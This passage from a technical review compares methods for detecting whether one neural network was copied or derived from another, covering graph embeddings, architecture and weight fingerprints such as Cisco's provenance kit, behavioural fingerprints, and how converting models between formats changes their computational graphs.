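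To answer a query with embedding $H_q$, the system computes the cosine similarity

$$\frac{H_q \cdot H_i}{\|H_q\| \, \|H_i\|}$$

for every stored model $i$ and returns the models with the highest values. A model from a family nobody has described still gets a list of nearest neighbours.

### How well the retrieval worked

Pei and colleagues collected 12,517 real architectures from public repositories and recorded each graph by running the model. They trained on 90% of the architectures and used the rest as queries. Their baselines were a GCN applied to the whole graph and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much to weight each neighbour.

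The scores for the first 20 results were:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean average precision | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.737 | 0.598 | 0.686 |
| GAT | 0.756 | 0.542 | 0.610 |
| Pei and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.593 | 0.705 |

Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first result is correct, 1/2 if the first correct result comes second, and so on. The other two scores count all the correct results and give more credit to those near the top. The new method is clearly better at putting a correct result first. The plain GCN has slightly higher average precision for 20 results, but lower for 50 and 100.

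Further tests suggest that the motifs contribute little. When Pei and colleagues cut the graphs into random pieces instead of motifs, the reciprocal rank fell only from 0.825 to 0.801 and the average precision from 0.593 to 0.589. Removing the family-level contrastive loss barely changed the reciprocal rank (0.824), but removing the loss that penalizes wrong family predictions reduced it to 0.565. Most of the performance on real models therefore comes from training on family labels.

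Pei and colleagues took those labels from the models' names. They searched for hints such as "former" and "roberta", then sorted the hints into three broad groups: convolutional, attention-based and other. A model with a misleading name gets a wrong label, and the system scores higher on the test if it reproduces the mistake.

The test's difficulty depends on which labels decided whether a result was correct. If a result only had to be in the same broad group, a random list would do well. For a group that makes up a share $p$ of the collection, the expected reciprocal rank of a random list is about $-p \ln p / (1-p)$, which is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 0.55 when $p$ is one third.

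For a second test that did not rely on names, Pei and colleagues generated 30,000 artificial architectures and sorted them into ten classes by edit distance. All three methods had a perfect reciprocal rank, so the test shows only that each can separate groups of designs built to be different.

### Checking a model's name against its layers

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, used structure to check the labels. Of the 108 Hugging Face users they surveyed, 52 explained how they recognise a wrong name, and 24 of those said they inspect the model. The researchers' tool, DARA (DNN Architecture Assessment), automates this inspection.

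DARA runs a model on a dummy input and records its computational graph, which is called tracing. The input might be a fixed piece of text for a language model or random numbers for an image model. DARA then simplifies the graph and puts its layers in a standard order. To order them, it gives each layer a hash that combines the layer's own description with the hashes of the layers it feeds, much like Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling run backwards from the output.

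The simplest version of DARA then counts 2-grams of layers, which are pairs in which one layer feeds the next, and how often each type of layer occurs with particular settings. In one image-captioning model, for example, a LayerNorm layer feeds a Linear layer 259 times, and 128 Linear layers have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. A small classifier learns to predict a model's labels from these counts, and DARA flags a model when the prediction disagrees with its creator's label.

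Jiang and colleagues tested DARA on 4,108 models from 81 families. In a later revision of the paper, the best version of DARA treats the list of layers as text and classifies it with a language model. It correctly predicted the family for 99.0% of models, the task for 76.3%, and a more detailed label that names both, such as AlbertForQuestionAnswering, for 72.0%.

The simple version identified families almost as well, scoring 95.7% with pairs of layers alone and 98.8% with the settings added. The test of ShadowGenes lacked a baseline of roughly this kind. The collections differ, but the result suggests that an investigator can identify most common families without tracing any pattern longer than two layers.

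The 99.0% is weaker evidence that DARA can catch false labels. Jiang and colleagues took the family labels from each model's configuration file, and Hugging Face's software normally reads the same file to decide which family's code to run. The label therefore largely determines the graph that DARA uses to predict it. A model with the wrong family in its file would probably fail to load properly. DARA could still help check a model's name, which its creator can choose freely, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the names DARA flagged were wrong.

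The random split into training and test data also made the task easier. Many Hugging Face models are fine-tuned versions of a few originals, so many test models probably had graphs that also appeared in the training data.

When DARA misidentified a model's family, it mostly confused near-identical designs, such as the speech models wav2vec2 and UniSpeech, which share an implementation. On the more detailed label, it confused language models that differ only in their last layers, such as question-answering and text-classification models.

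Jiang and colleagues could not load another 2,212 models, about a third of those they tried. Some did not work with the dummy inputs, some lacked configuration files, and others contained custom code that the researchers did not trust enough to run. Four kinds of model were too large to load. An investigator would often face these problems with a suspected copy. Jiang and colleagues suggest using DARA to detect plagiarism, but they did not test it on copied models.

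### Adding structure to a hash of the weights

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested for copying with a perceptual hash in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (CVPR 2025). A perceptual hash is a short code that, unlike a file hash, changes little when its input changes a little. Earlier perceptual hashes for models used only the weights, and Liu and colleagues found that these sometimes assigned similar codes to networks with entirely different structures. They included structure in the hash to reduce false accusations of copying.

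Liu and colleagues represent a neural network as a graph without operators. Each layer has a group of nodes for its inputs, a group for its outputs and a group in between, so the graph records layer sizes, which ShadowGenes discards. A graph isomorphism network, which can distinguish any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can, turns this graph into a structure hash. Liu and colleagues first trained it on graphs of 188 molecules, because no suitable collection of neural network graphs existed, and then on 98 graphs of real neural networks.

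Further layers merge this structure hash with one computed from the weights, and the result has $L = 100$ entries. The distance between the hashes of models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D(H_a, H_b) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(h_{a,t} - h_{b,t})^2,$$

and the method reports a copy when $D$ is below a threshold $T$. Liu and colleagues describe the entries as bits, but the distance between two strings of bits could never exceed 1, and they report distances as high as 375. The hashes they compared must therefore contain larger numbers.

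They tested copies that they had fine-tuned, pruned (by removing between 10% and 90% of the weights) or tampered with by adding random noise. They also compared 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of unrelated models. Their baseline was an earlier hash of the weights alone:

| Test | With structure, $T=0.1$ | Weights only, $T=0.1$ | With structure, $T=0.5$ | Weights only, $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies detected | 100% | 96.88% | 100% | 100% |
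| Copies detected after pruning the smallest weights | 100% | 96.35% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies detected after strong noise in half the weights | 60.06% | not given | 92.94% | not given |
| Unrelated pairs wrongly reported as copies | 2.69% | 9.50% | 10.45% | 17.46% |

Adding structure clearly reduced false accusations in this test. But the best results in the table come from different thresholds. At $T=0.1$ the method misses 40% of the most heavily altered copies, and at $T=0.5$ it wrongly flags about one unrelated pair in ten as copies.

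Even a false positive rate of 2.69% is high for searching a large collection. *ModelLakeFishing* (Liu, Dong and Miller, 2026) uses a collection of 3,016,439 models, most of them from Hugging Face. At that rate, comparing one model with all of them would produce about 80,000 false accusations, though the number could be quite different because the hash was designed for image networks.

The random pairs were also an easy test. They came mostly from a library of 325 image models with many different designs, so few pairs could have shared an architecture. The structure hash doesn't help distinguish two models with the same architecture. Such pairs matter most in a dispute over copying, but Liu and colleagues don't report a separate false alarm rate for them.

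### Advantages over signatures

Signatures are easier to explain than learned similarity scores, because each match points to particular nodes. With DARA's simple version, one can at least list the pairs of layers that two models share. A cosine similarity or a hash distance is a single number, and neither side in a dispute can easily see which parts of the models produced it.

Learned similarity should work better than signatures on unseen families, but these tests hardly measure that. Pei and colleagues split their data so that each family appeared in both the training and test sets. DARA's classifier can only choose among the 81 families it was trained on, so it would assign a new design to one of them and flag the creator's correct label as a mistake. ShadowGenes would usually find no match for a new design, which is a more useful result.

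Learned methods also depend more on correct labels than written signatures do, because wrong labels affect both training and testing. A wrong label in the test collection distorts a signature's score but doesn't change the signature.

Signatures need no training, but an analyst has to write them for each model family. Embeddings and hashes need training, but comparing two models afterwards takes almost no time. DARA's simple classifier takes 0.19 milliseconds per model once the features have been extracted. Loading and running the model, which ShadowGenes avoids, takes much longer and can be dangerous if the model comes with untrusted code.

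More recent research on graph embeddings has mostly had other aims. *DTA-GT* (2026) presents a network that uses the direction and arrangement of a graph's connections to predict an architecture's accuracy or speed before anyone trains it. The latest searches of large model collections do not use computational graphs. *ModelLakeFishing* computes its embeddings from names, descriptions, declared ancestry and past test results. According to *ModelTables* (2025), Hugging Face's own search uses names, descriptions and automatically written summaries.

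Recent work on detecting copies has also moved towards comparing weights. For example, *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares signatures computed from models' weights. There appears to be no published test of a graph embedding on a large collection that includes both known copies and independently trained models of the same design.

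## The view that only weights and behaviour can show derivation

Some people who trace the origins of models reject structural evidence of copying on principle. Cisco sets out this view in its *Model Provenance Constitution* (2026), which defines when one model counts as a derivative of another. Cisco wrote it because licensors, standards bodies and AI companies use different definitions, so two reviewers can examine the same pair of models and defensibly reach opposite conclusions.

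Cisco defines provenance by weights alone. Two models are linked if a causal chain connects the trained weights of one to those of the other, and otherwise they are independent. The chain can consist of further training, distillation, exact copying, or mechanical changes such as merging, pruning, format conversion and quantization (storing the weights with less precision). Any sequence of these steps also counts.

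On this view, shared architecture does not show derivation, and neither do shared training data, vocabulary or test results. Cisco lists eight kinds of resemblance that people might mistake for derivation, including two sizes of one family, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and similar designs that different teams developed independently. By this standard, correctly identifying a network as a ResNet-50 gives no information about where its weights came from.

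This strictness has practical reasons. If a shared design were enough to show derivation, the licence on one model could apply to its whole family, and a flaw in one model would raise false alarms about all the others. Cisco also tells reviewers to treat doubtful pairs as independent, because a wrong match leads directly to an accusation, while manual reviews and licence audits can still catch a missed match. Relying on these later checks may be optimistic, since reviewers have less reason to look at a model again once a tool has cleared it.

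### OpenLLaMA and Llama 2

Cisco cites OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as independent models that share a design. OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of Meta's language model LLaMA, and its developers trained it from scratch on different data. According to Cisco, it has the same architecture as Llama 2 and the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into fragments. A structural comparison should correctly put the two models in one family, even though neither model's weights came from the other.

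A model's weights can show that it was derived from another model. An investigator can write the weights of corresponding layers in the two models as two lists of $n$ numbers and compute their cosine similarity, the measure that Pei and colleagues used for embeddings. For two lists of independent random numbers centred on zero, this is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.0002 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Trained weights aren't purely random, but related models still score much higher than unrelated ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found an average similarity of 0.906 between related language models and 0.034 between unrelated ones.

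Direct comparison can still miss a real link. In further tests, Tang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.51 between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it through the programming model Code Llama. The additional training along that chain covered about 700 billion tokens in total. For descendants that developers had pruned to a smaller size, the similarity was below 0.03, no higher than for unrelated models.

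Cisco's definition is harder to apply to distillation. It counts a distilled model as derived even if it received no weights from the original, but training on text that another model wrote is not enough by itself to make a model derived. These cases are difficult to separate when a copier buys answers from a paid service and trains on them. Comparing weights is also unlikely to reveal a distilled copy that started from random weights, so an investigator who adopts Cisco's definition needs behavioural evidence as well.

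### How Cisco's kit compares models

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free program from April 2026, compares two transformer models, or one model against fingerprints of about 150 base models. It begins with the configuration file, which lists the settings of the architecture. If all the settings match, or the family and dimensions do, the program bases its score on that match. Otherwise it compares the weights in five ways:

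| Signal | What the program computes for each model | How it compares the results |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchors | The cosine similarity between every two embeddings in a chosen set | Correlation |
| Embedding lengths | A histogram of the lengths of all the embeddings | Cosine similarity |
| Normalization layers | One long vector that joins the weights of all these layers | Cosine similarity |
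| Layer energy | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Correlation across layers |
| Layer weights | A statistical summary of each layer | Average cosine similarity over the layers that both models have |

The embeddings here are the vectors that represent text fragments inside a language model. If $e_i$ is the embedding of fragment $i$, the first signal uses the table of values

$$S_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}.$$

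The program computes one such table for each model and correlates the entries of the two tables. It never compares an embedding in one model directly with an embedding in the other, so the two models can have embeddings of different sizes. The method should also still work if a copier reorders the entries of every embedding in the same way, because this leaves $S_{ij}$ unchanged.

The lengths of the embeddings reflect how often words occur in the training text. The normalization layers contain few weights, and according to Cisco they stay stable during fine-tuning. To compare layer energy, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then checks whether these values rise and fall at the same depths in both models.

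Cisco's announcement describes the last signal as a direct comparison of weight values, which should give a result close to zero for independent models, but the kit's documentation describes a comparison of statistical summaries. The difference matters because two independent models could easily have layers with similar averages and spreads even if their individual weights are unrelated.

The program combines the signals into an identity score,

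$$I = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k \in K} w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the result for signal $k$, $w_k$ is its importance, and $K$ contains the signals that the program could compute for that pair. Some signals may be missing, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. The program also compares tokenizers, but it leaves the result out of the score because independent models often share one. For example, StableLM and Pythia both use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX.

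### Results on 111 pairs of models

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and counted a score above 0.70 as a match. Cisco chose difficult cases, such as heavily distilled models, fine-tuned models that another organisation had renamed, and independent models with the same tokenizer. The kit detected every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative in the test. It also correctly classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated.

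Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1% (the share of reported matches that were real) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of related pairs that the toolkit found). These figures correspond to one false match and three missed pairs, matching Cisco's total of four errors.

Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture. It mentions a 12-layer model distilled into one with four layers and half the width, and a model whose vocabulary was rebuilt before further training on specialised text. Such changes would explain the missed pairs but not the false match, because neither model in that pair was derived from the other.

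One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be as high as 10%. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each signal should count. If these are the same pairs, which seems likely because the number matches, then Cisco tuned its method on the same data it used for testing, as the developers of ShadowGenes did, and its results have the same weakness.

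### The kit's own use of structure

The kit's configuration check conflicts with the Constitution, under which architectural similarity is never sufficient evidence of provenance. According to the kit's documentation, matching architecture settings are enough for a verdict of "Confirmed Match", without any evidence from the weights. Cisco also writes in its announcement that two models with identical specifications can be "confidently classified as related".

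Suppose someone builds a RoBERTa from the default configuration that Hugging Face publishes and trains it from scratch on their own text. Its configuration file could match the published RoBERTa's in every setting that affects the architecture. Under its documented rules, the kit would then report a confirmed match, although the Constitution classifies this case as an independent reproduction.

OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 must have avoided this outcome because the configuration check did not treat them as a match. They probably differ in some setting, such as the maximum length of text. If so, the correct verdict on this pair depended on an incidental difference, and the kit could still fail on two independent models whose settings match.

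In practice, the check may still be right most of the time. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, so many pairs with identical settings on a public website probably do share weights. This reasoning relies on how common each kind of pair is, so identical settings alone still do not prove derivation. A label such as "same architecture, weights not yet compared" would fit the Constitution better.

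The benchmark's published precision and recall are for the whole kit, including matches made from configuration files. Cisco says that the check of these files resolves a large portion of cases. Some of the kit's recall may therefore come from comparing structure, which makes the benchmark weaker evidence that comparing weights works better.

### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang, Shah and colleagues avoided the configuration check and used only the identity score in *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL. They examined whether a model's descent from another company's weights remains detectable after further training and release under a new name.

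The researchers chose Nemotron, a family of language models from NVIDIA, because its models have several documented origins. Some descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models, and others from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. They grouped the Nemotron models by documented origin and looked up each model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues.

The study took the 15 nearest neighbours of each Nemotron model by identity score from Cisco's catalogue of 184 models, and the nearest 100 by behaviour from VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. VAIL runs each model on a fixed input, uses a linear function to approximate how the model turns that input into an output, and builds a fingerprint from the sizes of the function's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how strongly it stretches its input in particular directions).

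The researchers then measured enrichment,

$$E = \frac{\text{average share of Qwen models among the neighbours}}{\text{share of Qwen models in the catalogue}}.$$

A value of 1 means that Qwen models are as common near the Nemotron models as in the catalogue as a whole. The results for the three groups were:

| Source of the Nemotron weights | Models, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Models, VAIL | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
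|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from the documentation. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. The probability of an ordering at least as strong was about 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's. These probabilities are probably too small, because several of the models are variants from one development series and aren't fully independent.

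The methods' results differ most for the models with NVIDIA's own weights. Qwen models appear near them no more often than chance would predict under Cisco's score, but more often than chance under VAIL's. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models could explain this, since NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training text. Training on that text would affect a model's behaviour without giving it any of Qwen's weights. They add that differences between the catalogues or the fingerprints could produce the same result.

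An enrichment of 1.74 is modest. It means that about three of a model's 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models, when chance would give slightly under two. Other Nemotron models with the same ancestry may have taken many of the remaining places. The study can therefore show that the groups differ on average, but it does not provide a test for a single suspect model.

The count also includes Qwen models of every size. Under the Constitution, a Nemotron model that descends from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 has no provenance link to a Qwen2.5 of a different size that Alibaba trained separately, yet both Qwen models raise the enrichment equally. Part of the result could therefore reflect family resemblance, including shared architecture. The study has no comparison group of independently trained models with Qwen's exact design, which would help to separate family resemblance from derivation.

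Chang and colleagues treat similarity in weights or behaviour as evidence that can support a claim of descent or prompt an inquiry, but they state that it does not prove any particular training history. For a firm verdict, the Constitution requires documentation from the publisher, verification of the model files, or authoritative analysis by a third party.

### Comparing behaviour across different architectures

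A copier can change the architecture while keeping most of the weights, for example by adding layers. Tests of behaviour are useful here because they do not require matching individual weights. ModelDiff (2021), an early example, compared how two models' outputs changed between pairs of inputs. NFARD (2024) compared the responses of neurons to ordinary inputs. Newer tests measure what happens inside large language models.

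Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging. They run two models on the same ten texts and record the activity of the neurons at the output of a transformer layer. They then use independent component analysis, a statistical procedure, to sort each model's neurons into 64 "functional networks", groups that tend to be active together. For each group, they average the neurons' activity at every text fragment, which gives a curve over the course of the text.

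The method compares every curve from one model with every curve from the other by rank correlation, which measures whether two curves rise and fall together regardless of their scale. After averaging over the texts, it takes the highest correlation as the score. The models can have different widths and depths because the method compares only the curves.

A score above 0.5 counts as strong. Llama 2 scored 0.95 against its own chat version, while the chat version scored 0.21 against OpenLLaMA, so the test distinguishes the two pairs where a structural match would not. SOLAR, which its developers built by extending Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48, scored 0.57 against Mistral 7B, also above the threshold.

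However, some pairs of models whose weights have no established link score just as high. The 7-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 against each other. After the researchers removed half the weights from a copy of Llama 2, it scored 0.50 against the original. Any threshold low enough to count the pruned copy as a match would also count the Qwen pair as one. Liu and colleagues consider the Qwen result a success because the models belong to one family, but under Cisco's definition it would be a false match.

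Tang and colleagues question whether similar internal activity shows derivation at all. They took seven language models with no known links and compared their representations, the lists of numbers each model's layers compute for a given text. On a scale where 1 means that two models have the same pattern of similarities between texts, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make unrelated models more alike, probably because they learn from similar data.

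The usual version of the measure they used, centred kernel alignment, can also score unrelated data as highly similar. It gave a similarity of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, while a corrected version gave 0.001. An earlier fingerprint called REEF uses the uncorrected version with 200 samples, and in the main test by Tang and colleagues, REEF wrongly reported every unrelated pair as related.

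Their own method, TrFP, measures how a representation changes from layer to layer. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the representation of a text after $l$ layers. At each layer, the method computes

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(0)}\|,$$

where $\rho^{(l)}$ is the size of the change relative to the current representation and $e^{(l)}$ is the total distance from the start. It also records how much $\rho^{(l)}$ differs from its value one layer earlier. These values do not depend on the order of the neurons, so a copier cannot disguise a model by rearranging them.

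The method collects these values for 200 texts and subtracts the average at each layer, which leaves the differences in how the model treats the texts. It then pairs layers at the same relative depth in the two models and computes their average cosine similarity. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 56 models, eight variants from each of seven families. The method made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated ones. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they treated two sizes of Qwen2.5 as unrelated, which fits the Constitution. The method told the two sizes apart.

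These results are better than those of the other behavioural tests, but all 56 models come from seven starting points, so the number of independent comparisons is much smaller than 770. The test also included no independent reproduction of another model, such as OpenLLaMA, where shared design would be most likely to cause a false match. An investigator needs access to the suspect model's internal representations, which a company that sells only the model's answers does not provide.

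A test that uses only outputs can avoid this last requirement. *Witness Overlap* includes results for one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues (2025), on 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test identified 146 of the related pairs and falsely matched one unrelated pair, giving a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%.

### Finding which model came first

Most of these scores stay the same if the two models are swapped, so they cannot show which one is the copy. *Witness Overlap* proposes identifying the copy by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

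Suppose two developers separately fine-tune the same parent model. Each moves the weights in a different direction, so from the parent, the paths to the two children are roughly at right angles. Seen from one child, though, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction, because the path to the other child leads back towards the parent. For models $A$ and $B$ and a witness $W$, the method computes

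$$C(A; B, W) = \frac{(B-A)\cdot(W-A)}{\|B-A\|\,\|W-A\|},$$

where each letter stands for the model's weights. It then computes $C(B; A, W)$ and takes the model with the lower value as the parent.

If the two children have moved equally far at right angles to each other, the value is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. More generally, let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between the changes that the two developers made, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the change in the child under examination divided by the size of the change in the witness. The method gives the right answer when

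$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The researchers tested this on 176 language models from 16 families and identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases. If a copier changes the weights only one-tenth as much as the witness's developer did, the condition requires $\rho$ to be below 0.05, so it may be hard to tell which of two nearly identical models is the parent. Models in a dispute over a renamed copy are likely to be that similar.

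The method also tends to identify the copy as the parent if the witness descends from the suspected copy instead of directly from the original, because the geometry reverses. An investigator must therefore already know something about the models' history to choose a suitable witness. All three models also need corresponding weights of the same size, because the method subtracts one model's weights from another's.

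The researchers took the correct answers from what developers had published on Hugging Face. This is reasonable for a test on public models, but it means that the accuracy measures agreement with declared histories. A model whose copier lied about its origin is unlikely to be labelled correctly in such data.

### The case for using structure first

People who use structural methods can accept most of these objections. A structural match can help an investigator choose which models to compare, even though it does not show derivation. ShadowGenes can suggest a model's family before anyone has identified a possible original, while a comparison of weights needs that original, or at least a fingerprint already taken from it. If a company keeps the original's weights private, only the company or someone it trusts can make the comparison.

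Checking structure first also requires less computing. Cisco says that its configuration check takes milliseconds, while comparing weights requires reading the whole model. According to Tang and colleagues, storing the weights for a direct comparison takes about 26 gigabytes for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and about 4 terabytes for the much larger Kimi K2. Their own fingerprints take less than 0.3 megabytes per model, but producing them requires running every model once.

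Structure narrows the search more for some types of model than for others. A match with an unusual design, such as DeBERTa's, may leave few candidates. Modern language models are more alike, and Cisco notes that those from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. A match with this common design could leave thousands of candidates, so an investigator would need the exact dimensions to shorten the list.

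A search limited to models with identical dimensions can also miss a model's source. It would not link SOLAR to Mistral 7B, for example, because SOLAR has 16 more layers. A signature that describes only the repeated unit would match both, just as one signature matches ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. An investigator could therefore compare weights with models of the same dimensions first, then with the rest of the family if none match.

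## Whether the same model gives the same graph in different formats

Comparing structure only works if copies of a model have similar graphs. Converting a model to another format can change its graph even when nobody is trying to disguise it, because each format has its own operators and conversion software often simplifies the model. Two ONNX files of the same model can also differ, since newer versions of the ONNX operator set have single operators for some calculations that need several in older versions.

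### What each format stores

Several formats besides ONNX store a computational graph. TensorFlow, Google's programming library for neural networks, has SavedModel and also TensorFlow Lite, a compact format for phones and other small devices. Core ML is Apple's format and OpenVINO is Intel's. PyTorch can save an "exported program", a record of the operations that a model performs on its data. Files in these formats normally contain the following:

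| Format | Name for a convolution | Attributes | Shapes | Weights | Node names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX | Conv | Yes | Inputs and outputs, optional elsewhere | Same file or a separate one | Optional |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Conv2D | Yes | Optional for most of the graph | Separate files | Yes |
| TensorFlow Lite | CONV_2D | Yes, sometimes including the activation function | Every array | Same file | Only for arrays |
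| Core ML | convolution or conv, depending on the version | Yes | Every array in newer files | Same file, or a separate one in newer files | Yes |
| OpenVINO | Convolution | Yes | Every array | Separate file | Yes |
| PyTorch exported program | aten.conv2d | Yes | Every array, with some sizes left open | Same archive | Generated automatically |

All these formats record operators and connections, which is all a signature needs. But a signature that lists Conv won't match anything in a SavedModel, where the same operator is called Conv2D, unless the program translates the name. Schulz and Evans's published pseudocode copies each operator's name unchanged into the format-neutral graph. Their working software presumably translates the names, or its signatures list the alternatives.

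Some files contain a graph but no weights. According to *torch.onnx* (2025), PyTorch's documentation for its ONNX exporter, the weights go in a separate file by default. This is necessary for large models because an ONNX file cannot exceed 2GB. The exporter can also omit the weights entirely, and an investigator who has just that file can compare only the graph's structure.

### ResNet-50 in three formats

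In their post for HiddenLayer, Schulz and Evans compared diagrams of ResNet-50 in ONNX, Core ML and TensorFlow. The flow of the residual unit was the same in all three.

The operators differed in two ways. ONNX had a separate Relu operator, while Core ML and TensorFlow had a general activation operator with ReLU as an attribute. The ONNX graph also lacked batch normalization.

Storing ReLU as an attribute is a problem for ShadowGenes because ShadowGenes leaves attributes out of its graph. Two of the broad signatures that Schulz and Evans wrote for ResNets and their derivatives differ only in the activation function that accompanies the convolution. One matches Relu or LeakyRelu, and the other matches Sigmoid. In a format that stores the function as an attribute, both would become a convolution followed by "activation". To tell them apart, the software would have to rename each activation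 node after its function before discarding the attribute.

TensorFlow doesn't always store ReLU this way. A SavedModel normally has a separate Relu operator, so the TensorFlow diagram probably came from a file saved by Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow. Keras's own files list layers instead of individual operations. TensorFlow can therefore produce two different graphs for the same network.

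TensorFlow Lite changes the graph further. Its converter usually merges a ReLU into the preceding operator and records the ReLU as an attribute of that operator. In ResNet-50, the branch Conv → Relu → Conv → Relu → Conv becomes three CONV_2D nodes in a row, and the Add → Relu block becomes a single ADD node. Without attributes, the graph no longer shows the activation functions.

This was an inspection of examples, not a measured test, and the diagrams appear to show different ResNet-50 models instead of one model converted twice. A proper test would convert the same models to every format and report detection and error rates for each.

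### Folding batch normalization into a convolution

Batch normalization rescales each channel of a convolution's output. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. After training, it uses fixed values, so it only multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. A converter can merge these two steps into the preceding convolution.

For output channel $c$, let $W_c$ be the convolution's weights and $b_c$ its bias, a number that it adds at the end. The convolution computes $z_c = W_c * x + b_c$, where $*$ stands for sliding the filter across the input $x$. Batch normalization then computes

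$$y_c = \gamma_c \frac{z_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are numbers the network learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Let $s_c = \gamma_c / \sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon}$. Substituting for $z_c$ gives

$$y_c = (s_c W_c) * x + s_c (b_c - \mu_c) + \beta_c.$$

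This is another convolution, with weight and bias

$$W'_c = s_c W_c, \qquad b'_c = s_c (b_c - \mu_c) + \beta_c.$$

For example, suppose a filter has a single weight of 2 and a bias of 1, and is followed by a normalization with mean 5, variance 4, $\gamma = 6$ and $\beta = 1$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, $s = 6/2 = 3$, so the new weight is $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the new bias is $3(1-5)+1 = -11$. For an input of 4, the original convolution gives 9, which the normalization turns into $6(9-5)/2 + 1 = 13$. The new convolution gives $6 \times 4 - 11 = 13$ directly.

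Folding each batch normalization into the convolution before it changes the graph and the stored weights, but the output stays the same apart from rounding. ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions, each with its own batch normalization, so folding shrinks its graph from about 175 nodes to about 122.

Folding doesn't move the boundaries between blocks, because a batch normalization node has one input and one output. The main branch of a standard unit is one block either way, with eight operators before folding and five after. A signature that lists the five operators exactly would miss the unfolded version, but wildcards in the right places would let it match both.

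Folding also affects comparisons of weights. Each new filter is a multiple of the old one, so the cosine similarity between them is 1, or −1 if $\gamma_c$ is negative. But if an investigator joins all the filters in a layer into one vector before comparing the files, the similarity falls because folding scales the filters by different amounts. Suppose the filters all have the same norm, and folding triples half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The similarity for the whole layer is then 0.89, even though one file is a direct conversion of the other.

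An investigator cannot undo the folding, because many combinations of filters and normalization values produce the same $W'_c$ and $b'_c$. To compare a folded file with an unfolded one, they have to fold the unfolded one too.

Whether a converter can fold the normalization nodes depends on the mode the model is in when a user exports it. PyTorch models have separate modes for training and inference, and PyTorch advises users to set the mode before they export. If they leave a model in training mode, the normalization nodes can remain in the file.

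### Layer normalization before and after opset 17

Transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the list of numbers $x$ that represents one text fragment:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Layer normalization computes its mean and variance from the input, so a converter cannot replace the whole step with fixed weights and must keep it in the graph. ONNX has had a single operator for it since opset 17. Files that use earlier opsets must represent it with simpler operators.

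The ONNX documentation page *LayerNormalization* gives a sequence of ten simpler operators equivalent to the single LayerNormalization operator. PyTorch's older export software typically wrote nine, because it divided in one step where the documented sequence takes a reciprocal and then multiplies. It also squared numbers with a Pow (power) operator instead of multiplying them by themselves.

In many transformers, layer normalization follows the Add node at the end of a shortcut. With opset 17 or later, Add → LayerNormalization is one block. The nine-operator version makes five blocks with the same Add node:

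| Block | Operators | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Add | Blocks B and C |
| B | ReduceMean | Block C |
| C | Sub | Blocks D and E |
| D | Pow → ReduceMean → Add → Sqrt | Block E |
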